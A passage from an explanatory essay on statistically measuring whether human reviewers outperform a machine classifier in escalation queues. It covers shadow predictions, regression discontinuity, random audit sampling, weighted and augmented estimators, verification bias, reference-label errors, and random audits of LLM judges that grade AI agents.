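The appendix gives slightly different values for some of these, such as 27.7 points for cifar10h. Several of the methods are designed to predict where people will do better than the machine. The simplest method just defers the cases on which the classifier is least confident, as in the invented queue. It gained 32.0 points on cifar10h and 25.5 on hatespeech at 90% coverage.

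The hatespeech results also show how the gain changes with coverage.

| Coverage | Gain on escalated cases | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (machine alone) | – | 87.8% |
| 90% | 29.5 points | 90.8% |
| 70% | 17.2 points | 93.0% |
| 50% | 9.1 points | 92.4% |
| 0% (people alone) | 3.1 points | 90.8% |

When the machine decided 90% of the tweets, the team was as accurate as people working alone, with about a tenth of the human work. Escalating more tweets reduced the gain per tweet because the machine was less often wrong on the additional ones. Team accuracy still rose until the machine was deciding about 70%, because the smaller gain applied to many more tweets. A manager who maximised the gain per escalated tweet would therefore escalate too few to get the best team accuracy.

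A large gain can also be a sign of a poor machine. Another method in the experiment had a gain of 46.8 points on hatespeech at 90% coverage, but its team accuracy was only 88.3%. Its classifier was right on 84.1% of all tweets, which left more errors for people to correct.

On galaxyzoo, an individual annotator was right on 74.3% of the images and the machine on 84.3%, but people were 9.6 points ahead on the tenth of images that the system deferred. That lead has a p-value of about 0.035, which would be significant at the usual 5% level if it were the only test. But Palomba and colleagues ran 665 tests, of which about 33 would look significant by chance even if no effect existed. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This lowers the cut-off to 0.0000752, so the galaxyzoo lead is not significant after the correction.

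They conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation for this dataset, but the result is too uncertain to support that. The uncorrected 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from just under 1 point to about 19 points, so a worthwhile gain remains quite possible. An organisation that examines one queue at one threshold makes only one comparison and doesn't need such a strict cut-off.

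Their finding about men and women in the X-ray data has a similar problem. At 80% coverage, deferral gained 26.2 points for male patients and a smaller amount, which was not significant, for female patients. Palomba and colleagues infer that deferral benefits men but not women. However, the system deferred only about 180 test X-rays in total at that coverage, and showing that the two groups differ would require a direct test of the difference.

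More generally, none of the human answers came from a working queue. People had labelled these datasets before any machine selected cases for them, so the estimated gains are accurate only if people would judge deferred cases as they judged ordinary ones. The clinicians' reaction to the deferral message is a reason to doubt that. The hatespeech gain is probably also too high because, as Pesenti and colleagues describe the dataset, the correct answer for each tweet is the majority vote of three annotators, and the person whose accuracy is being measured was probably one of the three.

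Most recent experiments that gave people deferred cases had other aims. Pesenti and colleagues studied the effect of an unbalanced queue, and the clinicians' study examined how people react when a model's answers are withheld. A live queue with stored shadow predictions would provide better evidence than either experiment on whether reviewers outperform the machine.

### When there are no shadow predictions

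Sometimes the machine's answers on escalated cases are unavailable because the system's owner won't release them to an auditor or because running the model is too expensive. Palomba and colleagues suggest using regression discontinuity in these situations, a method that dates from a 1960 study of whether public recognition helped students win scholarships.

The method compares cases just above and just below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, the machine decides a case with confidence 0.951 and a reviewer decides one with confidence 0.949, even though the two cases are practically alike. If accuracy changes suddenly at 0.95, the switch from machine to reviewer is probably the reason.

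To estimate how much accuracy changes at the threshold, an analyst needs the score, the decision and the correct answer for cases the machine decided as well as cases reviewers decided. The analyst fits one line relating accuracy to the score for the machine's cases and another for the reviewers' cases, giving more weight to cases near the threshold and none to distant ones. The gap between the lines at the threshold is the local effect, or the reviewers' advantage over the machine for cases at that score. The method doesn't estimate the advantage for cases further away.

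This works only if nothing else that affects accuracy changes abruptly at the threshold. The machine would have to be about as accurate on cases just inside the escalated set as on cases just outside it, and so would the reviewers. No one can check this directly, because it concerns the missing answers. Palomba and colleagues see no reason for the machine's accuracy to jump, but they warn that reviewers may put extra effort into cases they know the machine has deferred. Sending additional documents with escalated cases would also violate the assumption, since the jump in accuracy at the threshold would partly reflect the documents.

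An analyst can run three indirect checks. The first is to repeat the calculation at a false threshold, where accuracy should not jump. The second is to replace the real results with random ones, which should show no effect. The third is to see whether unusually many cases have scores just above or just below the threshold, which may mean that somebody is adjusting scores to influence who decides. The galaxyzoo data failed two of these checks. Accuracy seemed to jump at false thresholds, and the scores were bunched around a single value, so a tiny change in the score covered a large number of different images. The hatespeech data passed all three.

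On the synthetic data, the local effect was −35.6 points at 20% coverage and +48.5 points at 60%. It was not significant at 40% or 50%, where team accuracy was highest. This is the expected pattern. If reviewers are better than the machine at the threshold, escalating a few more cases improves accuracy, and if they are worse, escalating fewer does, so the local effect should be close to zero at the most accurate threshold.

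The real data produced many non-significant results. Palomba and colleagues suggest that the test sets were too small and that people and machine often did about equally well near the threshold. One of the few clear effects was +34.8 points on hatespeech at 90% coverage. The full data allow a rough check of this estimate. People were 29.5 points better than the machine on the tenth of tweets already deferred. Deferring another tenth raised team accuracy from 90.8% to 92.3%, so people were about 15 points better on those tweets. The true effect at the threshold therefore probably lies between 15 and 29.5 points. The estimate is higher, but its 95% interval, again worked out from the p-value, is roughly 18 to 51 points, which overlaps that range.

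Such wide intervals are typical because the method uses only cases near the threshold and doesn't pair reviewer and machine decisions on the same case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine is right on 92% of 200 cases on one side and reviewers on 90% of 200 cases on the other. Even in a simple comparison of the two percentages, the difference has a margin of error of ±5.6 points. A 2-point difference would need about 1,600 cases on each side to reach significance, and fitted lines generally need more. Regression discontinuity can show that reviewers are far better or far worse than the machine at the threshold, but an operator who can store shadow predictions should do that instead.

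### The average gain and the gain at the threshold

The local effect can have the opposite sign to the average gain. Suppose that reviewers are right on 90% of the 500 escalated cases nearest the threshold and the machine is right on 92%, both higher than in the earlier example.

| Escalated cases | Number | Reviewers right | Machine right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the threshold | 500 | 450 (90%) | 460 (92%) | −2 points |
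| All others | 1,500 | 1,150 (77%) | 740 (49%) | +27 points |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 1,200 (60%) | +20 points |

The average gain of 20 points is the figure for deciding whether escalated cases should go to people at all, since handing all of them to the machine would lose 400 correct decisions. The −2 points are the figure for deciding whether to move the threshold. If the machine took over only the 500 cases nearest the threshold, the organisation would gain 10 correct decisions and save 500 reviews. The 4-point rise in team accuracy is what the reviewers add to the whole operation, so it is the figure to weigh against their cost.

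A manager who knows only the average might reject the threshold change because the reviewers are 20 points better on average. If the manager knows only the local effect, perhaps from a regression discontinuity, they might conclude that the reviewers are useless and remove them from the 1,500 cases where the machine does no better than chance.

A difference of 2 points in 500 cases could easily be chance, even with shadow predictions. Suppose only the reviewer was right in 30 of these cases and only the machine in 40. McNemar's statistic is then 10² ÷ 70, or 1.4, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, and the 95% interval for the reviewer's accuracy minus the machine's runs from −5.3 to +1.3 points. The operator doesn't have to prove that the machine is better before letting it decide these cases. Even at the upper end of the interval, doing so would mean six or seven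 fewer correct decisions and 500 fewer reviews, which many organisations would accept.

### Number of reviewers, time and information

Comparing reviewers and a machine on the same cases is fair only if it is also clear how each side worked. Raghu and colleagues recognised this as early as 2019. They reached an error rate of about 3.5% by dividing the images between doctors and an algorithm, but this was partly because extra doctors read the images that were still left to people.

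Raghu and colleagues described human error as depending on the image and the effort spent on it, where more effort could mean more doctors or more of one doctor's time. They could measure the effect of extra doctors but not of extra time. Suppose the budget is one reading per image. If the algorithm takes half of the images, two doctors can judge each of the others. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so human effort was of little use there.

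The number of reviewers per case can greatly change the result. If one reviewer is right on 80% of escalated cases, a majority vote of three such reviewers would be right on 89.6%, and a vote of five on 94.2%. These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, which is optimistic because some cases mislead almost everyone. Still, an organisation that moved from one reviewer to three could report a much larger gain over the machine even if no individual had improved. The report should give the accuracy and cost per case of both a single reviewer and the vote.

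The comparison also needs to account for how much time reviewers have. Reviewers who are right on 80% of cases at two minutes each may do better with ten minutes and worse with thirty seconds. Accuracy measured in a special exercise with no time limit doesn't represent accuracy in a queue with a daily quota.

Reviewers and machines also tend to have different information. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the model used the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic data. The clinicians could also read about the patient's medical history, current medications and physical examination. If the clinicians had outperformed the model, this extra information might have been the reason rather than better judgement.

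Whether reviewers and machine should work under the same conditions depends on the purpose of the comparison. An insurer deciding whether to keep its reviewers should let them phone claimants if they normally do, because removing the reviewers would also end those calls. If the insurer wants to know whether reviewers or the machine assess a claim file more accurately, it should give both the same file. Running both comparisons would show how much the calls improve the reviewers' accuracy and whether a written summary of each call might help the machine.

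Reviewers can have useful information even when they are no more accurate than the machine. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) gives an example with four possible diagnoses, which depend on two yes-or-no facts. The machine receives only the first fact, such as a pattern in the vital signs, and the doctor has only the second, such as something the patient mentioned. Each can rule out two diagnoses but has to guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. The gain on escalated cases is therefore zero. Deferral cannot raise expected accuracy above 50%, however the machine uses its one fact to choose which patients to hand over, but a model given both facts would always be right.

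Doctors have information that the machine lacks. Pugnana and colleagues mention the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine variables to assess the risk from acute gastrointestinal bleeding. It doesn't include whether the patient takes anticoagulants, which physicians may consider. In the paper's experiments, asking experts for such information and passing it to a second model gave better results than deferring whole cases to the experts, provided that they supplied more than just an answer. If an organisation finds no gain from its reviewers on escalated cases, it should find out what they know that the machine doesn't before it removes them.

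## Sending a random sample of easy cases to reviewers

To measure how accurate reviewers would be on cases the machine would otherwise decide alone, the organisation needs an audit sample, which is a set of those cases selected at random with a known probability and sent to reviewers. Stored records don't contain reviewers' answers for these cases, because nobody asked reviewers to judge them. Shadow predictions only show how the machine would have done on the reviewers' cases.

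### What escalated cases cannot show

In the invented queue, reviewers were right on 1,600 of the 2,000 escalated cases, or 80%. They saw none of the other 8,000 and might have got all of them wrong or all of them right, so their accuracy over all 10,000 cases could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. Scoring more escalated cases would make the 80% estimate more precise, but the range would still be 80 points wide. An analyst could plot reviewers' accuracy against the machine's confidence and extend the line past the threshold, but that extension would be a guess about cases no reviewer has judged.

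*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a share of cases has no usable evidence, the range of possible overall rates is as wide as that share. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a fifth of the cases lacked evidence, and the overall rate could be anything from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%, but extrapolating from the other cases gave 43.1%, which is outside that range.

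The machine's 98% has the same weakness. It covers only the 8,000 cases the machine decided, not the escalated ones. Confidence scores that average 98% are only the machine's own estimates, and a figure from an old test set describes old cases. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) examines queues in which software approves or blocks some payments and analysts review the rest. Deng proves that past scores and results alone can never guarantee the current error rate, because the same records are compatible with every current automatic decision being right and with every one being wrong. The organisation can therefore use even a good audit sample to draw conclusions about next month only if it assumes a limit on how fast the error rate can change.

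### Drawing the sample

The operator first sets the probability, such as 5%, that an easy case will go to a reviewer and stores it with the case. The operator then uses random numbers to choose which cases to send. Staff may also want to review cases that seem suspicious or led to complaints, which is a good way to find faults. Those cases should stay out of the estimate because their chance of selection is unknown, so they can't represent the rest.

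Each band of machine confidence, such as 0.95 to 0.98 or above 0.98, should have its own random draw. Otherwise, the sample could by chance include very few cases from one band. The probability of selecting a case can differ between bands but must be above zero in each.

The sampled cases then go into the normal queue unmarked, because reviewers who recognised them might check them more or less carefully than usual. The organisation can tell reviewers that the queue contains audit cases, as long as it doesn't reveal which ones. It should also hide the machine's answer, as it does for escalated cases. The reviewer's screen must not show any action the machine has already taken on its answer, such as hiding a post.

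Finally, someone who doesn't know the reviewer's or the machine's answer has to decide the correct one. US lawyers do something similar when software searches a large collection for documents relevant to a lawsuit. ACEDS's *TAR protocol rules the roost in re broiler chicken* describes a court order that called for a mix of 500 documents a human reviewer had coded as relevant, 500 coded as not relevant, and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed because of the software. An expert in the case then judged them without knowing which group each came from. But in another case, according to the Northern District of Florida's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020), the two sides met several times and still disagreed about how many documents in such a test sample were relevant.

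*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random checks to keep the share of the machine's errors that nobody reviews near a chosen limit. Its method sends every case below a confidence threshold to an auditor, spot-checks the others with a small fixed probability, and raises the threshold when spot checks find errors. The method assumes that the auditor is always right. That may be acceptable for controlling a machine, but it means the method can't be used to measure the reviewers' accuracy.

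### What 400 cases show

Suppose the operator samples 400 of the 8,000 easy cases in the invented queue, and reviewers get 396 of them right. Adding these to the escalated cases gives 1,996 correct decisions out of 2,400, or 83.2%. That figure is misleading because easy cases make up a sixth of the reviewed cases but four-fifths of the incoming ones. Each sampled case has to count for 20:

(20 × 396 + 1,600) ÷ 10,000 = 95.2%

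The standard error combines the uncertainty in the two groups, each weighted by its share of all cases:

√(0.8² × 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 400 + 0.2² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 2,000) = 0.44 points

This gives a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 400 easy cases. The interval's lower limit is a little too high because the estimate rests on only four errors. An exact binomial calculation puts the reviewers' accuracy on easy cases between 97.5% and 99.7%, which corresponds to 94.0% to 95.8% over all cases.

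The same sample also measures the machine's accuracy. If the machine is right on 98% of the easy cases, about 8 of its 400 answers should be wrong. With exactly 8 errors, the 95% interval for its error rate would run from about 0.9% to 3.9%. An auditor could then say that the machine's accuracy on these cases is probably above 96%, but not that it is 98%.

On the easy cases, the reviewers' 1-point lead over the machine could be chance. If the reviewers and the machine never made a mistake on the same case, the formula for paired answers gives a margin of ±1.7 points, and it would take about 1,150 sampled cases for a 1-point lead to exceed its margin. Over all incoming cases, the reviewers lead by 4.8 points, mostly because of the escalated cases, and the margin is about ±1.5. So 400 audits are enough to show that the reviewers are more accurate than the machine over the whole queue, but not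 to show which is more accurate on the easy cases.

The 99% comes from reviewers for whom about one case in six is easy, and it might not hold if they handled the whole stream. Reviewers used to difficult cases might also look for problems that aren't there when they get an easy one.

### Sample size and samples without errors

Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the uncertainty. The table keeps the invented accuracy rates and changes only the number of easy cases sampled.

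| Easy cases sampled | Margin for reviewers' accuracy over all cases | Interval for the machine's error rate if 2% of the sample is wrong | Upper limit on the error rate if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±1.6 points | 0.2% to 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 400 | ±0.9 points | 0.9% to 3.9% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 | ±0.5 points | 1.4% to 2.8% | 0.2% |

A sample without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. The last column gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Deng turns the calculation round to find the smallest sample that could show the error rate to be below a given limit:

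n = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − limit)

This gives 149 cases for a limit of 2% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. These are minimums because they assume that the sample contains no errors. A machine with a true error rate of 1%, half the 2% limit, would make no errors in 149 cases only 22% of the time. An organisation that expects a few errors needs a larger sample.

### Weighting and the augmented estimator

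Counting each sampled case 20 times is an example of inverse-probability weighting, which Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, traces to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. In general,

estimate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (R ÷ π) × Y

where N is the number of incoming cases, R is 1 if a reviewer judged the case and 0 otherwise, π is the probability that a reviewer would judge it, and Y is 1 if the reviewer was right. Escalated cases have π = 1 and count once. Easy cases here have π = 0.05. On average, R ÷ π equals 1 for every case, so the estimate is right on average.

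The estimate can still be far off in a particular sample. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that the variance can be large when audit probabilities are small, and they set a minimum probability for every case. Suppose the system gives each easy case an independent 5% chance of being drawn, instead of drawing exactly 400. It might well draw 420. If reviewers got 416 of those right, the formula would give 8,320 correct decisions on 8,000 cases, an accuracy of 104%.

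The augmented estimator avoids most of this problem by starting with a guess for every case and using the audits to correct it:

estimate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [m + (R ÷ π) × (Y − m)]

Here m is a guess at the probability that a reviewer would be right on the case. Every case contributes its guess, and a sampled case also contributes a weighted correction for the guess's error. The next table applies three crude guesses to the easy cases, including m = 0, which reduces the formula to plain weighting. The last column is the 95% margin of error that random selection adds to the estimate over all 10,000 cases.

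| Guess for every easy case | Estimated correct: 396 of 400 | Estimated correct: 416 of 420 | Margin over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 7,920 | 8,320 | ±7.6 points |
| m = 0.5 | 7,920 | 8,120 | ±3.8 points |
| m = 1 | 7,920 | 7,920 | ±0.8 points |

All three guesses are wrong for some cases, but none biases the estimate, because the terms containing m cancel on average. A good guess makes the corrections small, so the result depends less on which cases the system draws. Drawing a fixed number of cases from each band, or dividing by the sum of the weights, also removes most of the extra noise.

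A prediction model can supply a separate guess for each case. If the operator trains the model on the audit result of the case it is predicting, the errors will no longer cancel. The usual solution is cross-fitting, which splits the cases into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others.

How much such a model saves depends on how well it predicts. Kim studied projects in which a large language model (LLM) rates every item and people rate a random subset. If the LLM's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the human ratings, 65 human ratings plus 2,000 LLM ratings give as precise an estimate as 200 human ratings alone. If they explain only 10%, extra LLM ratings hardly help. Predicting which easy cases reviewers will get wrong is probably closer to the 10% case, because those mistakes are rare and may often be slips. For a review queue, a constant guess near 1 therefore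 gives most of the benefit.

### How to divide the sample between bands

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, recommend using more of the labelling budget where a model is uncertain. The best sampling probability in a band is proportional to the standard deviation of its results, which is √(p(1 − p)) if reviewers are right with probability p. A smaller share of cases therefore needs auditing in a band where reviewers are nearly always right.

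The gain can be small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers would make 30 errors on the 6,000 easy cases in a high-confidence band and 50 errors on the other 2,000, which are in a lower band.

| Division of 400 audits | High band | Lower band | Margin over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the number of cases | 300 | 100 | ±0.78 points |
| Best possible | 230 | 170 | ±0.72 points |
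| Mostly in the lower band | 40 | 360 | ±1.35 points |

The best division reduces the margin by less than a tenth, while concentrating on the doubtful cases nearly doubles it, because each of the 40 audits in the high band then represents 150 cases. Kim gives a similar example with two groups of 500 items, where the LLM predicts human ratings much better in one group than in the other. The best division needs 94 human ratings. Sampling both groups at the same rate would need about 101 by Kim's formula, while putting most ratings in the well-predicted group needs 195.

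The operator also has to estimate where errors are likely. Poor uncertainty scores can make the results of uncertainty-based sampling very noisy (*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, 2025). A sensible plan is to start with the same sampling probability in every band and change it only after a pilot has shown large differences between bands.

### Random audits of AI judges

Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks through series of actions, face a similar problem of measurement. Experts are expensive, so developers often have an LLM judge decide whether an agent succeeded. They measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on a set graded by experts, and use these figures to correct every agent's success rate:

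corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Ameur and colleagues derive the error that results when an agent's work differs from the work in the graded set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge's specificity is always 90%, but its sensitivity is 85% on the graded set and 60% on one agent's longer tasks. If the agent succeeds half the time, the corrected success rate will be 33% instead of 50%. This is spectrum bias again, and it can reverse the ranking of two agents. In an earlier analysis that they cite but did not rerun, three judges' sensitivity was between 84% and 88% on the shortest third of web tasks and between 18% and 48% on the longest.

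As a remedy, they have experts grade a random sample of each agent's own work and then apply the augmented estimator. They prove that the estimator is unbiased even if the guesses are wrong, provided that the system draws audits independently with known probabilities and never uses a case's own grade to predict that case. They acknowledge that the result isn't new.

In 250 runs of a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, the usual correction was off by 16.8 points on average and never ranked all four agents correctly. The average error was 2.3 points with a random audit at a uniform rate and 2.1 points when the audit concentrated on uncertain cases. In a larger test, calibrating the judge separately for 48 kinds of task with 4,800 expert grades still left an average error of 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points for a random audit of 12% of the work being evaluated.

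They also compared the best division of audits between groups to one learned from a pilot. With 20,000 cases, the learned division barely improved on uniform sampling. With 500,000, it removed about three-quarters of the excess variance, but that excess was less than 8% to begin with.

Another of their simulations covers managers who check the results repeatedly and stop when they look decisive. When the researchers recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every case, up to 3,000 cases, the interval contained the true value throughout in only 53.5% of runs. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%. Gao and colleagues' version, which combines several judges' scores, needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval for human preferences between chatbots to 10 points, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. An operator who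 fixes the sample size and analyses the results once can use the ordinary interval.

The estimator and the sampling rules can be used directly to measure the machine's accuracy in a review queue. Applying them to reviewers takes more work, because Ameur and colleagues treat the human grade as the correct answer. To measure reviewers, an organisation needs both a reviewer's decision and a separate correct answer for every audited case. The evidence from Ameur and colleagues also comes mainly from simulations, which confirm the mathematics but don't show how people behave when an organisation audits them.

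### Verification bias

Many organisations check only the cases that the machine flagged. A moderation team may review removed posts when the people who posted them appeal, while nobody reviews the posts the machine left up. The denominator of the machine's sensitivity then omits the positives it missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

Begg and Greenes (1983) showed how to adjust for this error, known as verification bias, in medical tests. Their correction uses the results of the checked cases to estimate what checks on the others would have found. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

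| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cancers represent about 50. The correction lowers sensitivity to 57% (an estimated 67 of 117 cancers) and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

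The correction is again inverse-probability weighting, but here doctors and patients decided who had a biopsy. It works only if, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy resemble those who didn't. If doctors ordered biopsies for people with normal scans because of other symptoms, the correction would overestimate the number of missed cancers. Random sampling removes the need for this assumption.

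Even with a random sample, a few missed cases can change the estimate a lot. In the same example, finding 2 missed cancers instead of 5 would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%, and finding 1 would raise it to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the checks found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

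The bias was common in older medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies. It remains a concern for AI that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and rated three as having a high risk of bias, because their researchers might not have used the same reference standard for every case.

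One of those three studies also shows how little a small audit can reveal when positives are rare. By the review's figures, the software cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays and was right on 99.9% overall, but it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones, or a third. These missed cases made up only 0.1% of the X-rays it cleared, so a random audit of 400 cleared X-rays would have had a 67% chance of finding none of them. To measure sensitivity in such a queue, the operator needs to take a much larger sample or sample at a higher rate in the bands where missed positives are most likely.

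### Costs and alternatives

In the invented queue, auditing 400 easy cases adds 20% to the reviewers' 2,000 cases, and somebody also has to settle the correct answers. The sample would catch only about 8 of the machine's 160 errors on easy cases, so it is useful mainly for measurement.

Audits can pay for themselves if their results determine how much the system may decide on its own. Deng simulated this with records of online payments. The system could approve payments automatically only if enough recent audits showed that the risk of fraud was low.

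| Audit rate | Share of payments that people reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

An audit rate of 5% gave too little evidence to let the software approve more payments, and above 10% the audits took up the analysts' time. The best rate was different for other data, so 10% isn't a general recommendation.

To avoid delaying urgent decisions, the organisation can let the machine's answer take effect at once and have the reviewer judge the case afterwards, provided that it corrects any mistakes the audit finds. Privacy is a harder problem, because a person will now read messages or medical records that only software would have processed. Removing names helps, but removing details that reviewers normally use would change the task. The organisation could exempt some kinds of case, but exempting 500 of the easy cases would leave it with no evidence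 on 5% of the queue. This would add 5 percentage points of uncertainty to overall accuracy unless the organisation assumes that those cases resemble the rest.

Sampling less often saves time but makes the evidence older. Deng lowers the acceptable error rate to allow for possible change since the audits. Suppose the limit is 2% and the organisation assumes the machine's error rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a week. If the audits are ten weeks old on average, they have to show an error rate below 1%, which takes at least 299 cases instead of 149. If they are twenty weeks old on average, no number of them is enough. A small random sample every week is therefore more useful than a large one once a year.

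Using archived cases from before automation takes less work than sending new ones to reviewers, and it causes no delay. Reviewers decided easy cases then, so the organisation may already have their answers. But the cases, the rules and the reviewers may all have changed since, and the machine may have learned from those decisions. It is safer to use the archive as a source of guesses for the augmented estimator and correct them with a small fresh sample. If reviewers were right on 97% of the archived easy cases and are right on 99% of the fresh ones, the estimate will be close to 99%.

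## Establishing the correct answer for hard cases

Every calculation so far assumes that the correct answers are known. That is usually safe for easy cases, but a confidence filter sends reviewers the blurred scans and the posts that no rule quite covers, and experts often disagree about those. Whoever sets the reference standard will probably also make most of their mistakes on these cases, which are the ones the organisation uses to measure its reviewers.

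### Random errors

Suppose the reference standard in a yes-or-no queue is wrong on a share e of cases, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's. A reviewer with true accuracy a is then marked correct when both the reviewer and the reference are right, and also when both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must match.

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the reference's error rate, e, is 10% on escalated cases in the invented queue, the reviewers' measured accuracy falls from 80% to 74% and the machine's from 60% to 58%, so the gain falls from 20 points to 16. In general, random errors in the reference multiply the gain by (1 − 2e), so they shrink a real difference but can't reverse it unless the reference is wrong more than half the time.

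Errors in the reference answers lower the measured accuracy of a more accurate reviewer by more. If the reference is wrong on 10% of the escalated cases, a perfect reviewer would score only 90% on them, while someone tossing a coin would still score 50%. Reference errors also lower measured accuracy more on the escalated cases than on the easy ones. If the reference is wrong on 1% of easy cases, the machine's measured accuracy on them falls only from 98% to 97%, while the reviewers' measured accuracy on the escalated cases falls from 80% to 74%. The misleading gap between the machine on easy cases and the reviewers on hard ones then grows from 18 points to 23.

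An analyst who knows e can undo the damage:

a = (measured accuracy − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

The result depends heavily on e, though. With a measured accuracy of 74%, the formula gives 76.7% if e is 5% and 84.3% if e is 15%. To estimate e, the organisation can recheck a random subset of the cases using a more careful procedure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops this idea for large language models that grade other models' work. Its method combines many automatic grades with a small trusted sample and estimates the grader's error rates separately for positives and negatives. Restricting those rates to a plausible range made the estimates less variable but slightly biased, and helped most when trusted answers were scarce.

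### Errors that favour one side

Adjudicators, who settle the correct answers, may copy the machine's answer if they can see it. Suppose they copy it in a random 10% of the 2,000 escalated cases and are right on all the others. By the proportions in the paired table, the 200 copied cases would divide as follows.

| | Cases | Points for reviewers | Points for machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, both right | 100 | 100 | 100 |
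| Copied, only the reviewer right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Copied, only the machine right | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Copied, both wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Not copied | 1,800 | 1,440 | 1,080 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,560 (78%) | 1,280 (64%) |

When the adjudicators copy the machine's answer, the machine is always marked correct, and the reviewers are marked correct only if they gave the same answer. The measured gain is 14 points, less than the 16 points under random errors, even though the reference is now wrong on only 80 cases (4%) instead of 200. If the adjudicators copied the machine in a third of cases, the machine and the reviewers would both score 73.3%, and the measured gain would be zero.

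In a yes-or-no queue, a reference error changes the measured gain only if the reviewer and the machine disagreed on the case. The error then gives credit to the one that was wrong instead of the one that was right. Depending on which cases they affect, 200 errors could produce a measured gain anywhere from 0 to 40 points.

Some of those errors may favour the reviewers, because adjudicators have often had the same training and may be misled by the same details. If the reference were wrong on a random half of the 400 cases the reviewers got wrong, reviewers would score 90% and the machine would stay at 60%, a gain of 30 points over the machine.

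Stored decisions can't reveal such a bias. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, biases in the reference labels are "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", and investigating them nearly always requires experts in the field. Such a bias is easier to prevent than to detect. As in an audit, adjudicators should see neither side's answer and should preferably come from a different team.

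An organisation that adjudicates only the 800 disagreements can measure the gain, but it shouldn't assume that the answers to the other 1,200 cases were right. That would count the 200 cases that both sides got wrong as correct, making the reviewers appear 90% accurate and the machine 70%, so neither percentage should go into a report.

### Expert agreement and measured accuracy

*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's accuracy depends on agreement among the experts who set the reference standard. The study used 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection. Five radiologists had independently marked each X-ray for 12 findings, and their majority answer was the reference. Three other radiologists had read the same X-rays, and the researchers also tested three AI models.

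Averaged over the findings, the three radiologists were right on about 95% of X-rays when all five experts had agreed and 63% when the experts had split three to two. The 63% is close to what arithmetic predicts. If each radiologist has a 60% chance of siding with the majority, another radiologist from the same pool should score about 60%, and would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more out of 100. If the chance of siding with the majority were 90%, the chance of scoring 80 or more would be 99%.

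The machine's apparent standing changed as well. These are the results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Experts in the majority | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy | Radiologists' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |

If a filter had sent people only the most contested X-rays, a large lead would have looked small. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially if overall accuracy is below 80%, along with the number of expert opinions, cases and positives at each level. The 80% threshold is only a rule of thumb. They support it by saying that someone guessing would reach 80% on 30 yes-or-no cases about 2% of the time, but the binomial formula gives 0.07%.

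Sorting cases by human agreement also favours people. X-rays on which five radiologists agree are ones that radiologists find easy, and a model may find different ones easy. The 26-point lead therefore probably overstates radiologists' general advantage.

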